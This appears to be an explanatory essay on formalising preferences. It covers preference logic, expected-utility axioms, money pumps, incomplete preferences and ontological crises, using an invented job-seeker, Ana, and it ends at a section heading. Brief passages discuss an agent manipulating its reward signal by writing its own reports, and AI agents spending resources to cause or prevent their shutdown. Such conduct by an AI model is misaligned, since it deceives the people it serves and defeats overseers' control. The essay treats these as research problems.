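# Formalising Preference: What Kind of Object Preferences Are, and How to Extract a Particular Person's

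## What are the two problems, and who separated them?

In philosophy, economics and decision theory, a preference is a comparison. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee, but may like both or neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the study of how such comparisons fit together to Book III of Aristotle's *Topics*. Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright produced the first complete logics of preference, in 1957 and 1963 respectively. Such a logic specifies which comparisons follow from others, and its author need not know what any particular person prefers.

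Someone who wants to build a machine that acts on a person's preferences faces two problems. The *structure problem* is to work out what kind of mathematical object a preference is and how such objects combine. The *extraction problem* is to work out which of those objects belongs to a particular person, who forgets things, makes mistakes and sometimes acts against her own interests.

### The basic terms

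Ana, an invented job-seeker, has four offers.

| Offer | Pay | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A | high | none |
| B | low | much |
| C | none | as much as B |
| D | none | none |

A *preference relation* is a comparison, "at least as good as", defined over a set of things called its *domain*. Here the domain is the four offers. Ana strictly prefers A to D if A is at least as good as D for her but D is not at least as good as A. She is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is, her relation leaves the pair unranked. A relation is *complete* if it leaves no pair in its domain unranked, and *incomplete* otherwise.

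Suppose Ana likes more pay and more free time, other things being equal. This settles four of the six pairs: she prefers B to C, C to D, and therefore B to D, and she also prefers A to D. It doesn't settle A against B or A against C, because in both pairs she would have to give up free time to get more pay.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each thing in the domain so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. If Ana ranks the offers A, B, C, D from best to worst, their utilities could be 4, 3, 2, 1 or 10, 3, 2, 1. The online essay *How Not to be Stupid* gives the general rule that applying any strictly increasing function (one whose output always rises when its input rises) to a valid numbering of a ranking produces another valid one.

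Whether offer A is numbered 4 or 10 makes no difference while the domain holds only the four offers, because both numberings give the same ranking. It matters if the domain also includes a fair coin toss that gives Ana offer A on heads and offer D on tails, and she values gambles at the average of their outcomes. On the numbering 4, 3, 2, 1, the toss is worth 2.5, less than the 3 of offer B, so she should take B. On the numbering 10, 3, 2, 1, it is worth 5.5, so she should toss the coin. Even someone who knows her ranking of the four jobs perfectly can't tell from it which numbering to use for the gamble.

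The last basic term is *strategy*, a full specification of what an agent outputs for every possible input. Ana's strategy would list what she says and does in response to every offer, question or interruption that could reach her. This is different from her preference, because it contains everything she would ever choose, including the choices she would make because she misread a contract or had slept badly, and she may not want a machine to repeat those on her behalf.

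### Why a designer would want exactness

A friend who handles Ana's affairs while she is abroad can work from loose instructions, such as "a decent salary and some time to myself", because the friend knows her well enough to fill in the rest and can call her when in doubt. A program has only what its designers and its training have put into it, and it will still produce some output in situations that nobody foresaw. When its account of Ana's wishes doesn't cover a situation, it follows a default, even if nobody chose that default with her in mind.

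Much work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want) has used numbers to be exact. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this the "preferentist" approach and characterises it by four theses. One is that people act roughly to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function or a reward function can represent. (A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions, and an agent is modelled as trying to accumulate those numbers.) Another is that alignment with a single person is preference matching. Saying that a utility function can represent Ana's preferences answers the structure problem, but matching a machine to her preferences also requires solving the extraction problem for her.

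Both problems arise in current engineering. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes those judgements as an indirect measure of the reward developers actually want. It also says the method draws on three bodies of work: the study of human preferences in philosophy, psychology and economics; optimal control and reinforcement learning; and modern deep learning. Each has its own assumptions about what a preference is, so developers collect large amounts of preference data without a shared account of what the data describe.

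### Nesov's two comments

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, explicitly separated the two problems in January 2010. *Open Thread January 2010* (2010), a page for miscellaneous discussion on the forum, includes a request for comments from someone writing a sequence of blog posts on Friendly AI (an AI whose goals are good for people). Nesov's remarks fit that setting, since he promised to explain his motivations towards the end of his own current blog sequence.

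When the conversation turned to combining preferences, another participant worried that the problem was circular, since one must know how to combine preferences from different systems to state exactly what human preference is, but must consult human preference to know how they should combine. Nesov replied that already having a preference would not help, because anyone who consults it about what should result from a merger will only get the same preference back. In his own work, he was for the time being trying to get a better idea of "what kind of mathematical structure preference should be", and leaving aside how to point to the particular object that represents a given imperfect agent.

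The word "imperfect" matters in that description because if agents never erred, one could perhaps read their preferences directly from their behaviour. For an agent who errs, somebody has to decide which behaviour expresses the agent's preferences and which is a mistake. A general theory of what preferences are is not enough to decide this for a particular agent.

Nesov's interlocutor suggested that the structure might be an ordering on all possible execution histories of all possible computations. An execution history is the complete record of a program's run. If a universe is something that a program could compute, such an ordering can rank whole universes, and it can express any preference except one about universes that no program could compute. The interlocutor himself noted that the ordering, though general enough for nearly everything, seemed rather useless for working out how to merge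 two preferences, and Nesov agreed. A solution to the structure problem therefore has to do more than represent any preference. Ana's preference about the four jobs would certainly fit somewhere in an ordering of all computable universes, but the ordering doesn't help anyone work out how her wish for money and her wish for time combine into one ranking.

Nesov responded to the proposal by asking what distinguishes an agent's preference, the strategy it will follow, and its whole algorithm. He also objected to building preferences out of histories of the universe, since nobody will ever know the universe's true laws with certainty. He said that he had no self-contained results and that his working hypotheses were too messy to summarise.

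The distinction became clearer in April 2010. By then Nesov was proposing to treat preference as an ordering on an agent's possible strategies, which he called syntactic preference. Some readers thought he meant that a machine should simply copy a person's strategy. They reasonably asked what anyone would gain by that, since a machine that did exactly what Ana would do would share her blind spots. Nesov protested that he had never described a way of extracting a preference from a human. One participant then said that Nesov was talking only about "what kind of object preference is", and had not said what analysis would lead from an agent's program to that agent's preference. Nesov agreed, correcting only the vocabulary.

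Nesov also suggested that the two problems may need different materials, because many different programs can implement the same strategy. He thought that a preference, once defined, only has to rank strategies, regardless of how an agent would compute them. But the strategy alone may not be enough to find out which preference a particular person has, and one may have to look at how the person works internally. He presented this as a strong suspicion, without proof.

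It would be simpler to let people write down their preferences and skip extraction. Nesov thought this hopeless, because human preference holds too much detail for anyone to write out. A critic agreed about the detail but denied that the conclusion followed. The critic imagined a person with the full complexity of human values who would still give up all her other goals to fill the universe with one simple good, if she could. A machine with that one goal would serve her well, and the goal would fit on a single line. The critic asked how anyone knows that people are not like this. Nesov answered that recognising an acceptable simplification would already require a more precise judge than a human being. That is a fair reason to distrust a short list of values, but it gives no reason to think that an extraction procedure is available.

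Nesov presented the two problems as parts of one engineering task and said which of them he was working on. Others had already studied both. Logicians had worked on the structure of preferences for half a century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has separate sections on preference logic and on the relation between preferences and choice.

*Preference*, a wiki entry by pedrochaves, Grognor and Nesov last revised in September 2012, divides the task differently. It lists four steps for an AI that deals with preferences: acquire them from a user, for instance by question and answer; build a mathematical model of them; find a symbolic language to represent them; and reason with the result. Putting extraction before the mathematics suits a shop that wants to recommend films, but it hides a difficulty. Whoever writes the questions has already decided what the user will compare and which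 answers to allow. For example, a questionnaire that offers Ana only "A" or "B" cannot record that she is unable to rank them.

### Length, and Ana

What length is and how long this table is are different questions. The answer to the first is that lengths are quantities, that any two stand in some ratio, that they add when you lay rods end to end, and that the choice of unit is arbitrary. Someone who has never seen the table can know all of this. A carpenter with no view on what makes length a quantity can still measure the table with a marked stick and see that it will fit through the door.

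The comparison also shows how a mistake about the kind of object spoils the measurement. No amount of care with the ruler will settle how long a round table is until someone says which line across it counts. In one respect, however, the comparison makes extraction look easier than it is. Anybody who doubts the carpenter can check the table with a second ruler, but it is much less clear what one could use to check a measurement of Ana's preferences.

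The structure problem concerns the form of Ana's preferences. Does her preference relation compare job offers, the lives that would follow from them, or gambles over those lives? Must it rank A against B, or may it leave them unranked? If she has one ranking by money and another by time, what operation combines them? The extraction problem is to find out whether Ana herself ranks A above B. If she signs the contract for A, is it because she prefers A, or because her father is in the room?

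Her case shows that one problem can be solved without the other. Her liking for pay and time already settles four of the comparisons. Suppose that her preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z. Suppose also that someone has established that preferences are complete. Then A can go in only five places: above B, level with B, between B and C, level with C, or below C and above D. This solves the structure problem for these four jobs but leaves open which of the five rankings is Ana's.

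The opposite case is just as common. Ana's sister may know that Ana prefers B to A without ever having heard of a utility function. But she knows Ana's preference only for that pair. To work out Ana's preference about the coin toss between A and D, she would have to ask Ana again or assume something about how preferences over jobs extend to gambles. That assumption would be part of an answer to the structure problem.

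Now suppose the designer gets the structure problem wrong by assuming that Ana's preferences are complete. If they may be incomplete, three more candidates join the five: Ana may leave A unranked against both B and C; she may rank A above C and leave it unranked against B; or she may rank A below B and leave it unranked against C. Suppose the first of these is true, so the right answer is missing from the designer's list. The program repeatedly asks her to choose between A and B. She has to press something, so she presses each about half the time, and the program concludes that she is indifferent. Since she prefers B to C, it infers by transitivity that she also prefers A to C, and it turns down C on her behalf in favour of A, even though she doesn't rank A above C. More questions about A and B would only strengthen the wrong conclusion, because the error is in the list of possible answers,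 not in the data.

Stuart Armstrong took up both problems in 2019 with a research agenda for finding comparisons in a person's mental models and combining them into a utility function. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* covers the combining step. In 2020 John Wentworth asked what a person's values refer to when those values are about things that initially exist only in that person's model of the world.

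## Does a preference have to be a utility function?

A preference doesn't have to be a utility function. It can take that form only if it meets certain axioms, and people disagree about whether a sensible person or a capable machine has to meet them. The axioms are about the form of a ranking, so they apply equally to rankings of job offers, whole lives or anything else.

### The four axioms

Numbers that work for gambles need a domain that contains gambles. The members of this domain are *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. (Offer B for certain is a lottery too, with one entry.) Write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists four standard axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries. The other two are:

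- Independence: if X is strictly better than Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z is strictly better than pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X is strictly better than Y, and Y than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly better than Y, and some other mixture of them is strictly worse than Y.

Ana prefers offer B to offer C. Suppose she gets D if a coin lands tails, and can choose to get either B or C if it lands heads. Independence requires her to choose B, because her choice doesn't affect what she gets on tails. Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Ana would violate it if D meant deportation and she turned down every gamble that included D, however small the chance of D and however good the other outcome.

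### From the axioms to numbers

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a preference over lotteries satisfies these four axioms if and only if some utility function u on outcomes represents it. This means that lottery X is at least as good as lottery Y exactly when the expected utility of X (the average of u over its outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least that of Y.

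To see where the numbers come from, suppose for the moment that Ana's preferences are complete and that she ranks the offers A, B, C, D from best to worst. We give A the number 1 and D the number 0. We then offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and D otherwise, and adjust p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, then u(B) = 0.7. If we do the same with C and she is indifferent at p = 0.2, then u(C) = 0.2.

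These two answers also determine choices she hasn't been asked about, such as the choice between B and a fair coin toss between A and C. She regards C as equal to a 0.2 chance of A with D otherwise, so by independence that gamble can replace C in the coin toss. The toss then gives her A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and D otherwise. She regards B as equal to a 0.7 chance of A with D otherwise, so she takes B. Comparing expected utilities gives the same result, 0.6 against 0.7, because the utility of a job on this scale is the chance of A, with D otherwise, that she regards as equally good.

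The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. With A at 30 and D at 10, B would be 24 and C would be 14, and the coin toss would be worth 22, still less than B. In general, if u represents her preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.49, 0.04 and 0. That keeps the ranking of the four jobs but makes the coin toss worth 0.52 and B worth 0.49, which wrongly implies that she would choose the coin toss.

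On both valid scales, the step from B to A is three fifths the size of the step from C to B. The ratio of B's value to C's differs between the scales, so we can't say how many times as good B is as C. The scales also provide no common unit for comparing Ana with someone else, which is a problem for anyone who wants to merge two people's preferences. The numbers don't measure pleasure, either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, earlier economists derived preferences from quantities of pleasure, whereas utility numbers of this kind are constructed to fit preferences.

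So far, we have assumed that Ana is told the probabilities. Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem without that assumption, using different axioms. He derived both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Suppose Ana can bet either on the firm winning a certain contract or on a fair coin landing heads. Either bet gives her job A if she wins and D as a consolation if she loses. If she prefers to bet on the firm, she evidently thinks it more likely than not to win the contract. Enough comparisons of this kind determine a probability for every event she might bet on.

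### Pumping money out of a cycle

An agent's preferences can have a utility function of this kind only if they satisfy the axioms. The most famous argument that preferences should satisfy them concerns transitivity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector. She prefers a red stamp to a blue one, the blue to a green one, and the green to the red (the colours are added here). She enters the shop with the red stamp and will pay 10 cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers.

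1. The dealer offers the green stamp for the red one plus 10 cents. She accepts.
2. He offers the blue for the green plus 10 cents. She accepts, and has now paid 20 cents.
3. He offers the red for the blue plus 10 cents. She accepts.

She has the stamp she came in with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again.

The argument assumes that she can compare combinations of stamps and money, and that there is always some sum she will pay for the next swap, however much she has already paid. A collector who stops paying after one cycle of swaps loses only a little money. Still, it's hard to see how her ranking helped her, since she paid to end up with the stamp she started with.

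The dealer exploits a cycle of strict preferences, but transitivity requires more than the absence of such cycles. A drinker who likes her coffee unsweetened might be offered a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last, so her indifference isn't transitive. Someone could lead her from the first cup to the last by free swaps and then charge her to go back, but she could refuse any free swap without going against her preferences.

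Or suppose Ana thinks A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but has no view about A and C. She violates transitivity too, but her preferences contain no cycle for a dealer to exploit. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only *Suzumura consistency*, which means that no chain of "at least as good as" may lead back to its start if any link in it is a strict preference. Ana's preferences meet this condition, unlike the coffee drinker's.

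A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for completeness and the other three axioms. Thornley points out that the arguments for the other three assume completeness, so the book's case for all four axioms depends on it.

### When a raise doesn't settle it

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted completeness. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes them calling it "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid is appropriate or even convenient. It also quotes Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness. Aumann thought all the axioms were implausible as descriptions of people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

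Ana's preferences can be incomplete even though she has to do something when someone offers her A or B. If she reliably picks neither, she may be indifferent, or her preferences may be incomplete because she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where she neither prefers one offer nor is indifferent between them. To test which it is, we can slightly improve one offer. Let A+ be offer A with an extra 20 euros a month, which Ana definitely prefers to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B, since A+ is better than something exactly as good as B. If she is instead as stuck between A+ and B as she was between A and B, she has a preferential gap.

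The program in the previous section recorded Ana as indifferent between A and B because she pressed them equally often. Offering her A+ could have revealed the mistake.

Further thought may or may not close a gap in a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three cases: she has a ranking but hasn't discovered it yet, several rankings would be equally faithful to her, or the alternatives can't be compared, as in a choice between the destruction of the pyramids and the extinction of the giant panda. Careful questions will help if Ana simply hasn't read the contracts, but if she has no ranking to discover, they will more likely create one.

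One argument that a gap is a defect is a money pump Ruth Chang proposed in 1997. Ana holds A+. Someone offers her B in exchange for it, and later plain A in exchange for B. She may accept the first trade because she doesn't prefer A+ to B, and the second because she doesn't prefer B to A. She then has A, although she could have kept A+, which she strictly prefers. Her strategy is *dominated*, meaning it leaves her worse off in some respect she cares about and better off in none.

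Thornley replies that the agent's preferences allow her to accept both trades but don't require her to. She can adopt a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option she has already turned down. After trading A+ for B, she then refuses to trade B for A. Thornley shows that this policy protects her from every money pump of this type and never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can work out what she would do later and take it into account now.

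For the proof, suppose she turned down x to reach a choice between y and z, and the policy forbids y because y is worse than x. If z were worse than y, the policy would force her to take the worse option. But z would then also be worse than x, by transitivity. With foresight, she would have seen that both options were worse than x and taken x, so she would never have faced this choice.

Ana does have to remember what she has turned down, because whether she accepts A in place of B depends on whether A+ was available earlier. That seems a modest requirement for a person or a machine with a memory.

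Thornley mainly argued against the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show any agent without a utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He found that none of the theorems people cite show this. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies, and the "complete class theorem", which does, assumes complete and transitive preferences. A critic in the comments thought his definition of a coherence theorem was odd, and offered a small theorem showing that an agent that can't be money-pumped has no cycles in its preferences. The theorem has the agent name a price for every possible swap, which, as the critic acknowledged, already assumes completeness. The two ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing only about whether earlier writers had made a mistake.

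### A set of utility functions

If Ana's preferences have gaps, no single utility function represents them, but a set of functions can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. They proved that a preference over lotteries satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

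p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. The theorem holds for any compact set of prizes, which includes any finite list such as Ana's.

Suppose her preferences come from two scores.

| Offer | Pay score | Time score |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 10.5 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

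B ranks above C because it scores higher on pay and the same on time. A and B are unranked because each scores higher than the other on one of the two, and this is still true if A+ replaces A.

We can repeat the calibration by offering Ana B against a gamble with a chance p of A and D otherwise. The gamble scores 10p on pay and nothing on time. B is better up to p = 0.4. Above that the two are unranked, even at p = 1. Ana is not indifferent at any probability. If an interviewer insisted on an indifference point, she would probably give a number, and the interviewer could not tell from it that she had made it up on the spot.

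The set U also contains every weighted average of the two scores. Including these averages doesn't change the preference, because whenever both scores rank one option above another, so does their average. If w is the weight on pay, A ranks above B when w is above 0.625 and level with B at 0.625. Between 0.5 and 0.625, A falls between B and C. At 0.5 it is level with C, and for smaller positive weights it falls between C and D. These are the five complete rankings that the previous section found compatible with Ana's liking for pay and time. Her actual preference consists of the comparisons that all five share.

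*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives the same interpretation in general terms. An incomplete preference can be interpreted as the rankings shared by every member of a family of complete preferences. The family may represent a real coalition or one person's conflicting wishes.

A designer could pick one weight, say 0.6, and get a single utility function that respects every strict preference Ana has. Aumann took this approach in 1962. In a draft of their paper, Dubra and colleagues object that one can't recover the preference from such a function. Anyone who received only the function for w = 0.6 would conclude that Ana ranks A between B and C, and couldn't tell that she has no view on A versus B or A versus C. The full set of functions keeps that information. It is also unique in much the same way as a single utility function. Two sets represent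 the same preference exactly when both generate the same functions through combinations with nonnegative weights, added constants, and limits.

Not everyone accepts that gaps between outcomes should carry over to gambles like this. Let B+ be B with the same 20 euros added, and suppose a recruiter has tossed a coin and hidden the result. The left envelope holds A+ if the coin fell heads and B+ if it fell tails. The right envelope holds B if heads and A if tails. The left looks plainly better, since it gives Ana even chances of A+ and B+, while the right gives her even chances of A and B. Yet whichever way the coin fell, she has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes, so it seems she could take either. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must take the left, and rebut two arguments for letting her choose either. The rule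 of Dubra and colleagues also favours the left envelope, since it has a higher average on pay and the same average on time.

### Do the gaps last?

The set of functions determines which lotteries Ana prefers, but not what she does when the functions disagree. Most of the recent dispute is about those cases.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth interpreted a missing preference as a wish to keep whatever one has. He pictured the agent as a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. For finitely many outcomes, he argued, such a committee can represent any preference without cycles, and the smallest one that works has one member for each dimension needed to draw the ranking. Ana's committee needs two members, one for pay and one for time. Wentworth claimed that such a committee wastes nothing, and he gave financial markets as an example, since traders won't spontaneously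 redistribute wealth among themselves. He left uncertainty as an open problem.

Four years later he withdrew the claim. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, credit the counterargument to Nate Soares and illustrate it with two friends who share a pizza. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. Each can veto a trade. John vetoes going from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes going from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. So before trading starts, they sign a contract under which each gives up that veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

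The same contract would work on Ana. Imagine 200 people with her preferences. 100 hold A and will be offered B, and the other 100 hold B and will be offered A+. If they all keep what they have, 100 end up with A and 100 with B. Suppose instead that each person, before knowing which group she will be in, commits to accepting the offer with probability 0.3. On average, 30 move from A to B and 30 from B to A+, which leaves 70 with A, 100 with B and 30 with A+. In effect, some people have moved from A to A+ without any change in anyone's chance of B, so pay has gone up and free time hasn't gone down.

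Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* when one option beats another and a third is unranked against both. This happens whenever two options stay unranked after one of them is slightly improved. They argue that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that can bind itself will gain by filling the gaps. They also argue that an agent without strong incompleteness already has a utility function. They don't present this as a rigorous proof. They assume that the committee looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades, that its members agree about which offers are likely, and that their values stay the same over time. They suggest ways to relax each assumption but don't work them out.

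Commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". He agreed that an agent who follows this rule will pursue dominated strategies. Suppose Ana has job A and can swap it for B, then B for A+. If she vetoes every move between unranked jobs, she stays at A when she could have had A+, but she doesn't have to follow that rule.

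Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, worked out an alternative in which the agent compares whole plans and discards any that is strictly worse than another available plan. Here she discards "keep A", because swapping twice gets her A+. The plans that end with B and A+ both remain, and she may pick either. Petersen proved that an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences who chooses this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result extends to uncertain outcomes if the agent reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree. So incomplete preferences don't by themselves imply dominated strategies. Wentworth and Lorell's argument depends on the veto rule, so it fails for agents who plan.

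In an exchange under Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that a complete ranking would predict the wrong choices in other situations. When offered A, A+ and B, the agent may take either A+ or B, so if its preferences were complete, it would have to be indifferent between those two. It would then always take B+ when offered A+, B and B+, because it prefers B+ to B. But Petersen's agent may still take A+.

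That answer is right about what the agent would be willing to choose, but Wentworth was asking about what it does. He had in mind Thornley's proposal to make AI systems safe to switch off by giving them no preference between being shut down sooner and later. For that purpose, Wentworth said, the gap must show in the agent's behaviour, which means the agent must never spend resources to get the shutdown button pressed or to keep it from being pressed. Another commenter raised the same worry with the chain from A through B to A+. An agent that starts with A and sees the whole chain will reliably leave A for B, although it has no preference between them. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either B or A+, and that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions meant to keep the agent from interfering with the button. He hadn't yet worked out how those conditions combine with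 his own rule.

Petersen also considered agents who discover new options over time. They may have to favour one unranked option over another because of something they turned down earlier, but he proved a limit on this. If the options fall into separate classes, where options are comparable within a class but not across classes, the agent is still free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. Ana's offers don't divide like this, because she can compare A with D, and D with B, but not A with B. So this guarantee doesn't cover her, though Petersen's results about sure losses and sure gains still do.

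The argument continued in May 2026, when a post titled *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* linked to Petersen's article.

The rule for handling gaps matters as much as the set of functions when building a machine to act for Ana. Suppose the machine keeps her in her present job whenever pay and time favour different jobs. Then Wentworth and Lorell's contract would benefit her by her own standards, and a clever enough machine might propose it. If she signs, she will sometimes act on a ranking of A and B that she didn't have when the machine first asked.

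## What are preferences about, if the agent's picture of the world may be wrong?

The theorems about utility functions take the domain as given. Ana's domain was a list of four job offers, and nobody questioned whether the offers existed or what "pay" and "free time" meant. A machine that acts for her over many years will have to rank far more than four offers, and its picture of the world may change. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. The ontology problem is that if a preference refers to something in that ontology that turns out not to exist, it is unclear what would then satisfy the preference.

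Suppose Ana leans towards offer B because it would leave her time to visit her grandmother's grave, and she believes the visits make her grandmother's ghost happy. If there are no ghosts, a machine acting for her could ignore this reason for choosing B. It could protect the visits anyway, assuming she would still value them as a mark of respect, or it could try to keep her believing that the ghost is happy. The order axioms don't favour any of these policies, because each is compatible with a ranking of the offers that satisfies the axioms.

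People do revise their preferences when their picture of the world changes. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Goals based on the old view of life become obsolete or even nonsensical, and the person has to reconstruct preferences that fit the new one. A machine with a fixed utility function needs someone to give it a procedure for doing this.

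### Carrying a utility function into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent calculates temperature from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model of the world, in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear at all. Its utility function still needs the movement of atoms as an input, but the new model doesn't supply it.

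One solution is to define the goal by the agent's own observations, which it will have whatever the world is made of. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about what it does to its environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. For example, a machine whose goal is to receive reports that Ana is well can write the reports itself.

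His own method translates the utility function from the old model into the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. The two models share only their possible actions and observations.

The translation is a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

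U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U(t), summed over the old states t.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new. With a good pair of maps, each model can be used to predict what happens in the other. For example, to predict the result of moving left in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, move left there and translate the result back. If T₀ and T₁ are the tables of transition probabilities for the same action in the old and new models, then ψT₀φ should be close to T₁, and φT₁ψ should be close to T₀. The two models should also agree about observations after translation. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

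He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search got stuck at several different maps, and the second column below shows the best one from ten runs. The third column gives the translated utilities for the agent's actual goal. The fourth, added here, applies the same map to a different goal, in which the four old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

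| New square | Old square | Only the right end counts | Each step right is worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

So the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But the translation loses some information. Translating from the old model to the new and back recovers each of the old model's two middle squares with a probability of about 85%. When the agent starts from the new model instead, it recovers the middle one of five squares only 28% of the time.

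One critic objected that a translated utility function can rise in steps. A robot might want to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions, then discover that each position is really ten smaller ones. A simple map gives the same value to all ten smaller positions within an original one, so the robot has no reason to move among them. Another reader answered that de Blanc's map is probabilistic, so the values can rise gradually, as they do in the fourth column.

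The critic's other example is harder to answer. Suppose a robot is risk-averse about some resource, so it would rather have one unit for certain than an even chance of two. It then discovers a second resource that its old model didn't contain. Its utility function doesn't settle whether it should be risk-averse about that one too. The critic thought the designer would have to supply *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to weigh them. One might favour utility functions that change smoothly between neighbouring states.

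De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It covers only finite models and takes too much computation for large ones, and he left open what to do if the agent's sensors or limbs change. The method also has no way to report failure. If the old model contains ghosts and the new one doesn't, the search will still return whichever map scores best, and the agent will then pursue whatever the ghosts have been matched with.

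### Ranking the runs of programs

Another approach is to choose a domain so broad that no discovery can take the agent outside it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed that preferences be an ordering on the execution histories of all possible computations. He suggested this again in January 2010, when he and Nesov discussed the structure of preference.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, knows its own source code and has a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data. It has to choose an output string Y. Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that calls S as a subroutine, so that a preference about the universe becomes a preference about how this program runs. Since the AI can't be certain which program its universe is, its designers give it a list of programs P1, P2 and so on, and a utility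 function U that assigns a number to each possible combination of their execution histories E1, E2 and so on. For each output Y, the AI estimates the probability P_Y of every such combination, and it chooses the Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).

One of Dai's examples shows how preferences about whole runs can affect a choice. A program gives the AI a balance of $100 and tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the AI to hand over the $100. On tails, it predicts whether the AI would have paid on heads and, if so, adds $10,000. If the prediction is always right, an AI that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An AI that would refuse has $100 either way. So Dai's algorithm pays, even when it sees that the coin landed heads, because its utility function covers both runs of the program.

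The utility function of an agent of this kind already covers programs with other laws, so evidence against classical physics doesn't cause a crisis for the agent. It doesn't have to revise the probabilities of the programs either. It looks for the programs that call S with its present input, or that depend on S's output in some other way, and ignores the rest because its choice doesn't affect them. Dai thought a general theory should by default go further and allow preferences over all mathematical structures.

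Nesov objected that the true laws of the universe will always be uncertain. Dai answered that if reality consists of the execution of all possible programs, we are uncertain only about which programs we are in, not about the laws of reality. Nesov didn't think one could make progress by assuming this directly.

The bigger difficulty is stating Ana's preferences in this form. A program that computes her universe might output the values of physical fields at every point and moment, with no entry for "free time". A utility function that favours runs in which she has more free time must find Ana in this output and recognise which of her hours are free. It must also do this for programs whose physics nobody has thought of yet. De Blanc's agent translates its goal when it changes its model, whereas Dai's designers have to translate Ana's goals into every possible model before they switch the machine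 on. Dai listed the faithful translation of preferences as a major open problem.

### Ranking strategies first

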